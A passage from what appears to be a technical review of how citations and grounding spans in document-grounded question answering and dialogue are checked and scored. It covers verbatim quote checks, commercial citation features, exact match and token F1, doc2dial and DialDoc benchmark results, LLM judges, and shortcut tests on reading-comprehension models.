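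The method repairs quotations whose wording is nearly right, even if their meaning is wrong. Suppose the model writes the snippet "You can renew a child's passport." It shares five words with the real sentence, "You cannot renew a child's passport", and the two have seven distinct words between them. The index is 5/7, or 0.71, so the software would accept the match and display the real sentence. "Children's passports cannot be renewed" is an accurate paraphrase, but it shares only "cannot" with the original, so it scores 1/10 and fails.

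On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, document F1 and snippet F1 measure how well the chosen documents and passages match the gold ones. Similarity measures how close each claim is in meaning to its citation, using vectors from a small language model.

| Model and method | Document F1 | Snippet F1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 33.9 | 12.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 74.6 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
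| Qwen3-8B, repaired afterwards | 81.0 | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 18.2 | 12.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained | 39.4 | 30.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, repaired afterwards | 53.2 | 41.8 | 73.5 |

Both methods greatly improved the choice of snippets. Similarity fell by four or five points for Qwen but rose by about nine or ten for Gemma on ASQA, so the results don't support the general trade-off that Yeginbergen and colleagues describe between finding the right passage and matching the claim. Qwen's loss isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a model that makes up a snippet can make it echo the claim, while a real passage will usually resemble the claim less. The team also warned that writing claims and citations together probably inflates their similarity, whether or not the source supports the claim.

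Repairing the snippets did not always improve them either. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it lowered the F1 of Gemma's snippets from 28.8 to 20.9.

Enforcing the format also leaves some questions unanswered. When the output broke the rules, the system retried up to three times, with more randomness each time. If every retry failed, it replied that it could not answer from the documents. On ASQA the retries failed around 40% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been right, since the team suspected that some documents contained no explicit evidence to quote.

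### Citation features in products

Commercial systems usually return a pointer with the reply so that an application can highlight the source. Anthropic's citation feature splits plain text and PDF documents into sentences, and each citation covers one or more consecutive sentences. For plain text, the location is a range of characters. If the passport passage were the whole document, a citation of its first sentence would run from character 0 to 60, and one of its second from 60 to 97. For a PDF, the location is a range of pages. Developers who want a different unit can divide the document into blocks themselves and get block numbers back.

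Anthropic guarantees that any citations in a reply contain valid pointers, but not that every claim has a citation. A developer who asks for several facts from a document therefore has to check that each one came back with a citation. Asking for the answer only in JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none. Developers can also send a title and background notes with a document. The model reads these but cannot cite them, so a claim could rest on text that no citation points to.

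Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a similar feature from another language model company. That feature also returns start and end positions, but they mark part of the reply instead of part of the source. For the father's question, it would mark "five years" in the agent's answer and identify the source document, but he would have to find the supporting sentence himself. A developer could avoid that search by submitting each sentence as a separate document.

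By default, Cohere's model adds citations after it finishes its answer, which the company says aligns them more precisely with the final text. In a faster mode, citations appear as the model writes, and Cohere describes each one as appearing when the model uses the source. Neither mode can establish which documents the model relied on, though Cohere has told developers that citations show this. A citation added afterwards had no part in producing the answer, and one added during writing may still accompany a fact the model learned in training.

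### Checking the quotation word for word

A simple verbatim check often rejects accurate quotations from PDFs. Software that extracts text from a PDF may split words at the end of a line, insert spaces inside them or garble joined letters such as "fi". An accurate quotation of the passport rule would fail the check if the stored text read "A pass- port issued to a ch ild under 16".

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026), a benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 research papers, cleans up both the quotation and the extracted text before comparing them. If they still don't match, the program removes all the spaces and tries again. Removing punctuation as well would go too far, because the program would then treat 1.5 and 15 as the same number.

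Imran and Solanky considered using embeddings instead, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A program would accept a quotation if its vector was close to that of some passage in the paper. This would tolerate extraction errors, but it would also accept invented quotations on the right topic. For example, the vector for "You can renew a child's passport" would probably be very close to the vector for the sentence with the opposite meaning. They rejected embeddings for this reason, without measuring how often either method goes wrong. Their reasoning seems sound for a check meant to catch fabrication.

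Eight models answered 100 of the questions. The share of quotations that passed the check ranged from 70% for gpt-oss-120b to 84.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The quotations that failed can't all be counted as invented, because nobody measured how many true quotations the program still rejects, and most of the misses that Kartáč and colleagues found were harmless. An AI grader gave every model at least 4.7 out of 5 for the factual accuracy of its answers, so a model can evidently answer well and still give quotations that a program can't find.

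The check is also easy to pass in other ways. Some of the questions had a false premise, such as asking about the placebo group in a study that had none. Imran and Solanky gave full marks if the model refused to answer or if all its quotations occurred in the paper, so a model could describe the nonexistent placebo group, quote a real sentence about something else and still get full marks.

A quotation can also mislead because of where it starts. The passport page contains the exact words "renew a child's passport", but the word just before them is "cannot". The quotation is 24 characters long, which meets FullCite's minimum of 20. Anthropic's rule that a citation covers whole sentences would prevent this error, but it wouldn't help if the exception came in the next sentence.

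## How exact match and token F1 score a span

Span-selection benchmarks compare a quotation with the gold span, whereas a verbatim check compares it with the document. The benchmarks usually use exact match and token F1, two measures borrowed from question answering. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD with them in 2016. *DialDoc 2021 Shared Task* (Feng, 2021) used both to score grounding spans in the doc2dial contest that Daheim's team entered. *BOS Summary* (2026) applies the same formulas to QuAC, a set of student-and-teacher conversations about Wikipedia.

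### The procedure

The *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* converts the text of the predicted and gold spans to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces every run of spaces to one. If the two strings are then identical, exact match (EM) is 1 for that turn. Otherwise it is 0.

The clean-up stops a system from losing marks over a capital letter or a full stop, but it also deletes punctuation inside numbers, so "$15.00" and "$1,500" both become "1500" and match exactly. This is a bigger risk for short answers than for grounding spans, since two long spans would have to agree on everything else to match.

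For token F1, the script splits each cleaned string at the spaces and counts the words that the two have in common. (Its tokens are therefore whole words, unlike BERT's.) If a word appears twice in one string and once in the other, it counts once. With m shared words, the scores for a turn are

precision P = m / (words in the prediction)

recall R = m / (words in the gold span)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (words in the prediction + words in the gold span)

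If m is zero, F1 is zero.

Suppose a driver asks a licensing agency's agent how to renew, and the gold span is "Unless your licence was suspended, you can renew online", which has nine words after clean-up. The system predicts "you can renew online", whose four words are all in the gold span. Precision is 4/4 = 1 and recall is 4/9. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 4 / (4 + 9) = 8/13, or 0.62, and EM is 0. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values than the ordinary average does (0.72 here).

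The script then averages each measure over all the turns and multiplies by 100. A turn with a three-word gold span counts as much as one with a forty-word span, and a turn where the system returned nothing scores zero.

Some turns have no right span, because the document doesn't answer the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added more than 50,000 such questions to SQuAD. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* treats the gold span for these as an empty string. A system gets 1 on both measures if it returns nothing, and 0 if it returns anything else. A system that never answers would therefore get a respectable F1 of 48.9 on the test set, where the best model at the time had 66.3. For this reason, the script also reports separate scores for questions with and without an answer.

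The doc2dial contest scored only turns that the document could answer. DialDoc's *Shared Task* page shows a sample conversation about a clothing allowance for veterans, in which the user suddenly asks about student loans and the agent flags the request as irrelevant. The contest's EM and F1 don't measure whether a system would do the same or would instead select a sentence about clothing.

### What partial credit hides

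In the licence example, the prediction leaves out the condition, which matters most to a driver with a suspended licence, but it still gets an F1 of 0.62. It would get the same EM and F1 if the gold span were "As our guide explains above, you can renew online", which also has nine words, even though the missing words would then be padding that the driver doesn't need.

As with BLEU, a prediction can get a high token F1 while contradicting the gold span. If the gold span is "you can renew online" and the system picks "you cannot renew online" from elsewhere in the document, the two share three of their four words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If the document spelled "cannot" as two words, the prediction would contain every word of the gold span and F1 would rise to 0.89.

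*Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a wrong answer that received an F1 of 0.66 in ROPES, a dataset of questions about cause and effect that usually offer two options. The right answer was "tip B", and the model chose "tip A". The clean-up raised the score by deleting the "A" as an article, which left "tip", a one-word prediction with perfect precision. Without that step, F1 would have been 0.5, which is still high for a wrong answer to a question with two options.

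Averaging F1 over turns hides further differences between systems. A system that picks the exact span on 8 of every 13 turns and shares no words with the gold span on the other 5 has a mean F1 of 8/13. A system that drops the condition from the licence rule every time has the same mean F1, although it misleads every driver with a suspended licence. EM separates these two systems, at 62 and 0, which is a good reason to report both measures. But a system that always drops the padding also has an EM of 0.

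The mean partial credit on turns without an exact match is (F1 − EM) / (100 − EM), where F1 and EM are the averages over all turns. The ensemble of Daheim and colleagues had an F1 of 75.9 and an EM of 63.5 on the test set, so its mean partial credit on those turns was 0.34. This figure could come from many half-right spans or from a mixture of near misses and complete misses.

Small differences in score can also decide a ranking. Feng ranked the contest entries by the average of EM and F1. The second-place team scored 63.9 EM and 75.6 F1, and Daheim's team, in third, scored 63.5 and 75.9. The difference in EM is about three of the 787 test turns. On F1 alone, the two teams would have swapped places, and DialDoc offered $500 for second place and $200 for third.

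### The same words in the wrong place

The script doesn't use a span's location in the document. Suppose the licensing page has one section for cars and another for lorries, and both contain the sentence "You can renew online". If a lorry driver asks about renewal and the system picks the sentence from the car section, EM is still 1 because the text is the same. But if the lorry section also says that drivers need a medical first, a driver who follows the highlighted sentence to the car section will miss that requirement.

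Because token F1 compares words, it also gives a little credit to spans unrelated to the gold span. On the passport page, the sentence about five years scores 0.125 against the sentence about renewal because both contain "passport". Long spans have more of these accidental matches, on words like "you" and "to".

*MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meeting transcripts, avoids both problems by computing F1 over the positions of words. Its creators chose this version because the answers tend to be long sentences. A span from the wrong section scores zero, even if its wording matches the gold span. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for the passages that models give as reasons for their decisions, also compares positions, using intersection over union. This is the Jaccard index with positions in place of words, or the number of shared positions divided by the number covered by either span.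 Anything above 0.5 counts as a match.

By that rule, the prediction without the licence condition fails, because 4/9 is 0.44. But if the gold span were "If eligible, you can renew online", dropping the condition would give 4/6, or 0.67, and the prediction would pass. Intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is computed over positions, so it can't distinguish a condition from padding either.

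Scoring by position also creates errors when a page states a rule twice, as many do, in a summary at the top and again further down. A system that picks the copy not marked as the reference gets zero, even though it has found the same rule in the same words. Neither way of counting tests whether the two sentences apply to the same people, which someone who knows the page can judge.

### When several spans would do

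Often more than one span would be a good basis for the next turn. In DialDoc's sample conversation, the user asks what the clothing benefit is about. The recorded grounding is two sentences. One says that you may get money each year for new clothes, and the other says that this is a disability benefit known as an annual clothing allowance. The agent's reply repeats only the sentence that names the benefit. If the gold span is both sentences, a system that picks only the one in the reply gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.59.

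This probably happens fairly often in doc2dial, because its gold spans were drawn at random and some of the other candidates could presumably have led to an equally sensible turn.

Looser conversation rarely has a single right answer. For *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue* (2022), several people marked every relevant piece of text for turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. Only 5% of the dialogues had just one relevant piece. In 160 dialogues, the annotators didn't consider the gold sentence relevant, and in 136 of those they marked other text as relevant. Questions about passports have fewer acceptable answers than chat about a hobby, so the problem is probably smaller in doc2dial.

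The usual remedy is to collect several gold spans and give the prediction its best score against any of them. SQuAD has at least three answers for each question in its development and test sets, and QuAC has five. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) scored the same predictions from three SQuAD models against one reference and then against all of them, about three on average. Each model's F1 rose by around 7.5 points. Scores from datasets with different numbers of references are therefore hard to compare. Collecting extra references also costs money.

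Extra references also show how well people agree, which gives a rough ceiling for machines. On the first version of SQuAD, people scored 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1 against one another's answers, so an EM in the eighties could be as good as a person's. The comparison isn't quite even, because a human answer can't be compared with itself and so has one fewer reference to match than a system's answer. Choi and colleagues corrected for this on QuAC by leaving out one reference at a time and averaging the results.

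Choi and colleagues also reported how often a system's F1 on a question matched or exceeded human F1, and in how many conversations it did so on every question. The per-conversation figure is stricter and suits dialogue, where one bad turn can spoil the rest. But they excluded questions with human F1 below 40, which they considered the noisiest and which made up roughly a tenth of the annotations. Low agreement can come from careless annotators or from a question with several good answers, and a filter on F1 removes both kinds of question.

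Another remedy keeps the single gold span but allows the system more attempts. Daheim and colleagues reported EM@5, the share of turns on which the gold span is among the model's five best. Their ensemble had an EM@5 of 85.0 on the validation data, compared with an EM of 68.4. When the ensemble ranked another span first, the gold span was therefore often still in its top five, but EM@5 doesn't show whether the first choice was a good alternative or a mistake. It also doesn't describe what a user would see, unless the agent displays five spans.

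### Judging meaning instead of words

Ideally, a score would show whether the predicted span could replace the gold one. Bulian and colleagues define a candidate as acceptable if it has at least the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. A candidate may therefore improve on the reference by adding something useful, but may not leave out anything important. By this standard, "you can renew online" fails if the missing words are the condition about suspension and passes if they are padding, a distinction F1 does not capture.

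Bulian and colleagues had people apply this definition to SQuAD predictions that didn't exactly match a reference, and the raters accepted 55% of the pairs. F1 predicted their judgments poorly. Above zero, the proportion of acceptable answers was similar across the range, so an answer scoring 0.6 was about as likely to be acceptable as one scoring 0.3. "Infrequent rain" and "rain" score 0.67, although they are nearly opposite descriptions of the Californian climate. "Women" and "Queen Bees" mean the same thing in the context of a prediction by Nikola Tesla, but they score zero.

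The averages were less misleading than the individual scores. One model, XLNet, had an EM of 88.6 and an F1 of 94.2, while people judged 96.7% of its answers correct.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to automate them. Chen and colleagues tried BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their BERT vectors. They rated 500 inexact predictions on ROPES by hand and found that BERTScore had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with their ratings, compared with 0.59 for F1. A likely reason is that different answers, such as "tip A" and "tip B", have very similar vectors.

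Bulian and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on their human ratings. It agreed with raters on about 90% of new pairs, compared with 76% for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 83% with the best cut-off. They warned that the classifier was meant for short answers and that conversation might need different treatment. Adding the passage to the question as input made it slightly worse, so the final version doesn't read the passage. It therefore couldn't tell what a pronoun in a span refers to.

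Since then, researchers have mostly used prompted large language models as judges. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three such judges, EM and F1 with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with the human verdicts, against 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for EM. The judge's advantage would be smaller for span selection. The models in the study wrote their answers freely, often as full sentences, so EM marked many correct answers wrong. A span selector copies its words from the document, so it seldom loses marks for phrasing.

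The judge was also weak at catching omissions, the errors that matter most for grounding spans. On questions about people's jobs, its correlation with human verdicts fell to 0.35, because answers often listed more or fewer jobs than the reference. In one case the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician" and the model answered "hip hop artist". The judge accepted this and the human didn't. In a grounding span, the same kind of error could drop a condition from a rule. The 0.35 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 72 answers.

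Judging the parts of a span separately might help. *ListQA* (2026) has a language model mark each item in a list as correct or incorrect and then computes precision and recall over the items, so a missing item lowers the score. The model agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items. One could split a grounding span into its rule and its conditions in the same way, but would first have to decide what the parts are.

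Judges also vary in quality. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models, and 27 of them agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

A judge may also mark an answer by what it learned in training instead of by the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told the judges to mark by the reference. On science questions with plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, apparently because it contradicted their training. Something similar could happen with the passport page if the government cut the period to three years and the judge still relied on the old figure of five. The newer GPT-5 fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, so the problem may be fading, but it's a reason to test a judge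 on documents that contradict common knowledge before relying on it to score grounding spans.

Token F1 takes almost no compute and is good enough for some purposes. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse systems answer when a question arrives in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. In one set of tests, the average loss was 4.1 points by F1 and 3.8 by a model judge, and across configurations the two measures of the loss correlated at 0.94 or higher. Each comparison used the same system for both ways of asking, so many of F1's errors presumably cancelled out.

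Exact match (EM) and token F1 don't compare two systems fairly if the systems return different amounts of text. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), one model's F1 on questions about long conversations rose from 18.7 to 52.9 when only the prompt changed, because the new prompt asked for terse answers. Similarly, if two span selectors always find the right sentence but the second also returns the sentence after it, the second will have an EM of zero and a much lower F1, even on pages where the extra sentence states an exception the reader needed.

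## What the span-selection benchmarks have found

Much of what researchers know about span selection in dialogue comes from doc2dial, a dataset of conversations grounded in American public-service websites. In 2020, Feng and colleagues, who created the dataset, tested a BERT baseline on two tasks. The first was to find the span behind what a user had just said, and the second was to find the span for the agent's next reply before any of that reply existed. On the test set, the model scored 53.1 exact match (EM) and 66.6 token F1 for user turns, but only 34.6 and 53.2 for agent turns.

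A user's turn gives the model words to match. If the father says "It's for my nine-year-old", the closest text on the passport page is "issued to a child under 16". The agent's next turn hasn't been written yet, so the model has to predict what the agent will do. If someone asks only how long a passport lasts, the agent could ask whether it is for a child or say that a child's passport lasts five years, and these replies are grounded in different spans. A program chose the gold span partly at random, so some of its choices may be impossible for any model to predict.

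When the model missed the exact span, its mean partial credit was similarly low in both tasks (0.29 on the user's turns and 0.28 on the agent's), but it missed far more often on the agent's turns.

Feng and colleagues also concluded that questions in doc2dial depend heavily on the conversation so far, but their evidence is weak. Giving the model the whole conversation, newest turn first, instead of the last two turns raised EM by 1.1 points in each task. These scores are averages over three training runs, and in the agent task the standard deviation between runs was also 1.1 points. Compared with the last two turns in the same newest-first order, the whole conversation raised EM in the agent task by only 0.4 points. Earlier turns may still matter, since the baseline may have been poor at using them.

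The mix of turns also affects the score. In another version of the test, the researchers added questions that the document couldn't answer, taken from conversations about other documents. EM in the agent task rose from 34.6 to 41.3, mostly because the added questions were easy to spot. The model did slightly worse on the original turns.

### The 2021 contest

The DialDoc contest used the harder of the two tasks, predicting the agent's span, and left out questions that the document couldn't answer. Each of the 787 test conversations supplied one turn. Feng reported these results, with scores for a single model where the team had supplied them:

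| Team | EM, as entered | F1, as entered | EM, single model | F1, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | 67.1 | 76.3 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 63.9 | 75.6 | 59.1 | 71.6 |
| RWTH Aachen | 63.5 | 75.9 | 58.3 | 73.2 |
| Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | 60.7 | 75.0 | – | – |
| Konkuk and Kangwon | 58.7 | 73.4 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
| National Institute of Technology Karnataka | 58.6 | 73.4 | – | – |
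| Carnegie Mellon | 53.5 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 67.4 |
| Official baseline | 35.8 | 52.6 | 35.8 | 52.6 |

Washington entered DIALKI, the model by Wu and colleagues that picks a passage first, as an ensemble of 12 models. The ensemble raised EM by 5.3 points. Without it, DIALKI still had the highest EM, but its F1 was slightly below that of the fifth-placed team, which had entered a single model. With 787 test turns, each EM score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

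The winner beat the official baseline by 31.3 points of EM, but the baseline was weak because it used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. Daheim and colleagues, the Aachen team, ran the same method with BERT-large and got an EM of 51.5 and an F1 of 67.9. The larger model therefore accounts for half of the winner's lead in EM. DIALKI as a single model, also with BERT-large, scored 10.3 points higher than their run, and the ensemble added the rest of the lead.

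Model size probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two baselines, since switching from BERT-base to BERT-large gained DIALKI only 2.3 points. Daheim and colleagues attributed the difference between their run and the 2020 paper to slightly different data, but the official 35.8 came from the contest's own data, so something else in the set-up must have differed. The estimated gain from DIALKI's design is therefore either 23.7 points over the official baseline, with BERT-base in both, or 10.3 points over the Aachen run, with BERT-large in both.

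### New pages and new websites

Half of doc2dial's validation data concerns documents that don't appear in the training data. The BERT-base baseline had an exact-match (EM) score of 48.3 on familiar documents and 37.0 on unfamiliar ones. DIALKI's EM dropped much less, from 67.6 to 64.4, and its F1 hardly changed. Much of this stability seems to come from choosing the right passage, which DIALKI did for about 88% of turns whether or not it had seen the document before. Given the right passage, it found the exact span about three-quarters of the time.

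The unfamiliar documents still came from the same four websites as the training data. The contest's final test was harder in this respect, because it added conversations about Covid from a website absent from the training data. Feng did not score these conversations separately, but the models' accuracy on them can be roughly estimated. Training and validation used 4,135 of doc2dial's 4,793 conversations, which leaves 658 for the test, so about 129 of the 787 test conversations must have been the new ones. DIALKI with BERT-base had an EM of 65.9 in validation and 59.5 on the test. If it did as well on the test's familiar websites as in validation, it found the exact span for only about a quarter of the Covid turns.

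This estimate could be quite inaccurate. The validation set has about six scored turns per conversation instead of one, and Wu and colleagues had used it to choose their best model, which would somewhat inflate the validation score. But the estimate suggests that a good score on new pages from a familiar website doesn't guarantee a good score on a new website.

Conversations about "unseen" topics can also draw on passages from the training set. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset of social chat, DIALKI had a higher EM on unseen topics (35.5) than on seen ones (32.9). Wu and colleagues investigated and found that two-thirds of the passages behind the "unseen" conversations were in the training set.

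### Little progress after 2021

Later researchers couldn't get the contest's test set, so they reported scores on the validation set. Gao, Zhang and Lam (2022), in *UniGDD*, trained the language model T5 to write out the span and then the reply. Zhao and colleagues (2023) made CausalDD by adding their two million partly artificial dialogues to this approach. All the scores below are for the agent's span on that validation set.

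| System | Year | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, BERT-base | 2021 | 42.2 | 58.1 |
| Baseline, BERT-large, run by the Aachen team | 2021 | 56.3 | 70.8 |
| DIALKI, BERT-base | 2021 | 65.9 | 74.8 |
| Aachen's best single model | 2021 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
| Aachen's ensemble | 2021 | 68.4 | 78.8 |
| UniGDD, large | 2022 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 2023 | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| CausalDD, large | 2023 | 67.0 | 78.1 |

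Single models gained less than two points of EM in two years, and none matched the 2021 ensemble. Perhaps researchers had run out of ideas for improving the methods, or perhaps the models were approaching the limit of how accurately anyone can predict doc2dial's labels. None of these papers reports how well a person does at the task, so it is hard to say which.

The newer methods helped more when training data was scarce. With 1/32 of the training set, UniGDD's EM was over 20 points higher than a comparable cascade's. That gain could matter more in practice than another point of EM on the full dataset, because an agency with its own documents is unlikely to have thousands of labelled conversations about them.

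Zhao and colleagues wrote that CausalDD "even outperforms GPT-3.5", which is clearly true when CausalDD is trained on the full set of over 20,000 labelled turns and GPT-3.5 is given two worked examples. With 100 training examples, CausalDD's EM was 2.5. With a tenth of the training data, it was 20.1, less than half of GPT-3.5's score. Two examples can also hardly teach GPT-3.5 where doc2dial's software tends to cut its spans, a disadvantage that has little to do with finding evidence.

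In all of these tests, the system is told which document to use. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2021) removed that help in *MultiDoc2Dial*. They joined parts of doc2dial conversations about different documents and had 30 writers rework over 6,000 turns to fit their new context. For each turn, the system had to search passages from all 488 documents and then write out a span. The best baselines had an EM of about 26 and an F1 of about 44 on the test set. Search accounted for much of the difficulty. The right passage ranked first for at most 39% of turns, although it was often in the top ten.

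CausalDD later reached an EM of 51.0 on this dataset. UniGDD scored 45.8 with the same improved search, so most of the gain over the original baselines didn't come from CausalDD's extra training.

The second DialDoc contest used MultiDoc2Dial but stopped scoring spans. In *DialDoc 2022 Shared Task*, Feng, Patel and Wan (2022) report a winning F1 of 52.1, which measures the overlap between the system's reply and a human writer's. This score isn't comparable with the previous year's 76.3, so the drop doesn't show that span selection got worse. The top two teams still predicted spans as a step towards writing the reply. A separate test on Covid conversations was again much harder, with a best F1 of 34.7.

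### Where span selection stands in 2026

Current frontier models appear to have no published scores on doc2dial's spans. They would surely copy text more faithfully than GPT-3.5 did. Their EM might still be low if they had only a few examples to learn the dataset's conventions for marking spans, so a low score would need careful interpretation.

*Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) tests a related skill. It presents a spoken dialogue dataset in four languages, in which models have to choose the right snippets of knowledge from a few search results. Llama-3.1-8B had an average exact-match (EM) score of 18.8. This result is a poor guide to how well a leading model would find spans in a long document, because Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024 and the snippets come already cut.

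The ACL-Verbatim study, which Recski and colleagues published in May 2026, is closer to span selection, although it doesn't involve conversation. The table compares its 150-million-parameter classifier with the prompted language models on word-level F1. This score pools the words from all 100 test chunks, so it isn't comparable with the doc2dial averages. The broad prompt in the table encouraged models to select whole passages.

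| Model | Precision | Recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, broad prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, broad prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The classifier led because of its precision, but it missed more than half of the words the annotators had marked. It covered 36% of the gold spans completely, while Nemotron, another of the language models, covered 59% with the broad prompt. A user who needs every condition of a rule might reasonably prefer Nemotron despite its lower F1. Changing the prompt moved Mistral's recall by 17 points but barely changed its F1, so the models differ partly in how much text they select by default.

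The classifier's lead is fragile as well. Its F1 of 53.6 depends on a probability threshold of 0.2, which gave the best result on these same 100 chunks. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 49.3, barely ahead of GLM-5. The test was also small and included none of the leading closed models, so whether the classifier would beat them is unknown. The result is still decent evidence that a small trained model can perform about as well as much larger open ones at this task, at far lower cost.

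### What the gold spans record

Recski and colleagues marked the gold spans themselves and acknowledged that the work was subjective. One query asked about the conditions under which a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, treats two sequences as equivalent. They kept a single 92-character sentence from one passage of 4,700 characters and 76% of the text from another. They conceded that perhaps only a specialist in parsing could judge such cases reliably, and they did not measure how well annotators agreed. A second careful annotator might score 60 or 90 against their labels, so it is unclear how far the classifier's 53.6 falls below human performance.

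Doc2dial avoids one of these difficulties because its software chose each span before anyone wrote the turn. The label is therefore a good record of what the writer was told to write about, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent should have said next, which is what a user would care about.

Writers rejected about 4% of the turns, which gives some idea of how often the software chose badly. In three-quarters of the rejections, they complained that the chosen text was not a condition that applied to the user's request, and Feng and colleagues removed the affected parts of the conversations. But this rate probably understates the bad choices, since some writers adjusted their wording to fit a poor span instead of rejecting it. For example, a writer who had to base the agent's turn on "When it expires, apply for a new one" might have produced something passable even if the father had only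 asked how long the passport would last. The dataset would then record that sentence as the right answer to his question.

The writers for MultiDoc2Dial rejected almost nothing, which could mean that the outlines were better or that the writers were less inclined to complain. Experts judged 15% of a sample of 100 questions to be ambiguous, meaning they were likely to be relevant to a broad range of material. The figure rose to 20% when the experts saw the gold passage beside another passage that the search had found. Some of this ambiguity comes from having 488 documents to choose from, so the rate in doc2dial is probably lower.

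Wu and colleagues read 50 of DIALKI's misses on doc2dial in which the model had found the right passage but not selected the gold span. In 38% of them, the prediction overlapped with the gold span but had missing or redundant details. Another 16% were completely irrelevant, and 14% suited one of the user's earlier questions instead of the latest one. They blamed the gold label for only two of the misses (4%). This suggests that most of the misses were real mistakes, though the model's own developers judged them. Because the sample contained only misses, it also couldn't reveal bad labels that the model had matched.

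In social chat, by contrast, Wu and colleagues judged that 48% of 50 misses on Wizard of Wikipedia were appropriate choices and another 12% were better than the gold sentence. The model's EM of about 33 on that dataset therefore greatly understates how often it found something suitable to say.

All of these scores measure agreement with a dataset's choice of span. The winning ensemble of 2021 agreed with doc2dial's choice on two turns out of three. Where it disagreed, some of the spans it chose would have served the user just as well. Where it agreed, some of the spans were poor, and a writer had written the reply as well as the span allowed.

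## Tests of whether span selectors read the text

If the gold span is usually in the first sentence of a passage, or just after the previous answer, a model can score well by learning these positions instead of reading the text. Benchmarks seldom expose this because their test conversations usually come from the same source as their training conversations and share the same patterns.

Researchers test for such shortcuts by changing the input. They may remove something a reader would need, such as the question. Accuracy should then fall sharply, and any that remains came from a shortcut. Or they may change something a reader would ignore, such as the order of unrelated documents, which should not affect the chosen span.

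Training a new model on the reduced input shows how high a model can score on the dataset without the missing part, whereas changing the input only at test time shows what an existing model depends on.

### Early tests on single questions

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage describes Nikola Tesla leaving for Prague, and the question asks which city he moved to in 1880. The distractor was "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Software generated these sentences by swapping names, numbers and other words in the question for similar or opposite ones, adding a made-up answer and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that actually answered the question.

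When Jia and Liang chose the most damaging of up to five distractor sentences for each question, the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but taking the worst of several attempts counts ordinary slips against them. With one distractor chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

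Training on distractors raised one model's F1 under attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the front of the passage and used different made-up answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the made-up answers it had seen in training.

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested models without the real question or passage. On SQuAD, QANet's F1 was 79.1 with the real questions and passages, 14.8 when the passages were paired with random questions, and 4.0 when the passages were replaced with random words that had the possible answers scattered among them. Other datasets were much worse tests of reading. On one that asks for the missing verb in a sentence from a children's book, a model was right 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% with it.

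SQuAD passes this test, although models trained on it failed Jia and Liang's. A model that picks the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question needs both texts, so it fails when either is missing. But it doesn't need to understand them, so a distractor containing many of the question's words can lead it to the wrong answer.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested whether models learn where answers usually are. They trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions with answers in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 on the ordinary development set was 37.5, against 85.1 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. It scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else, so its score would have been high on a test set with the same skew as the training data.

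Their best remedy was to add a second predictor during training that knows only how often answers fall in each sentence. The training probabilities are then

p̂ = softmax(log p + g · log b)

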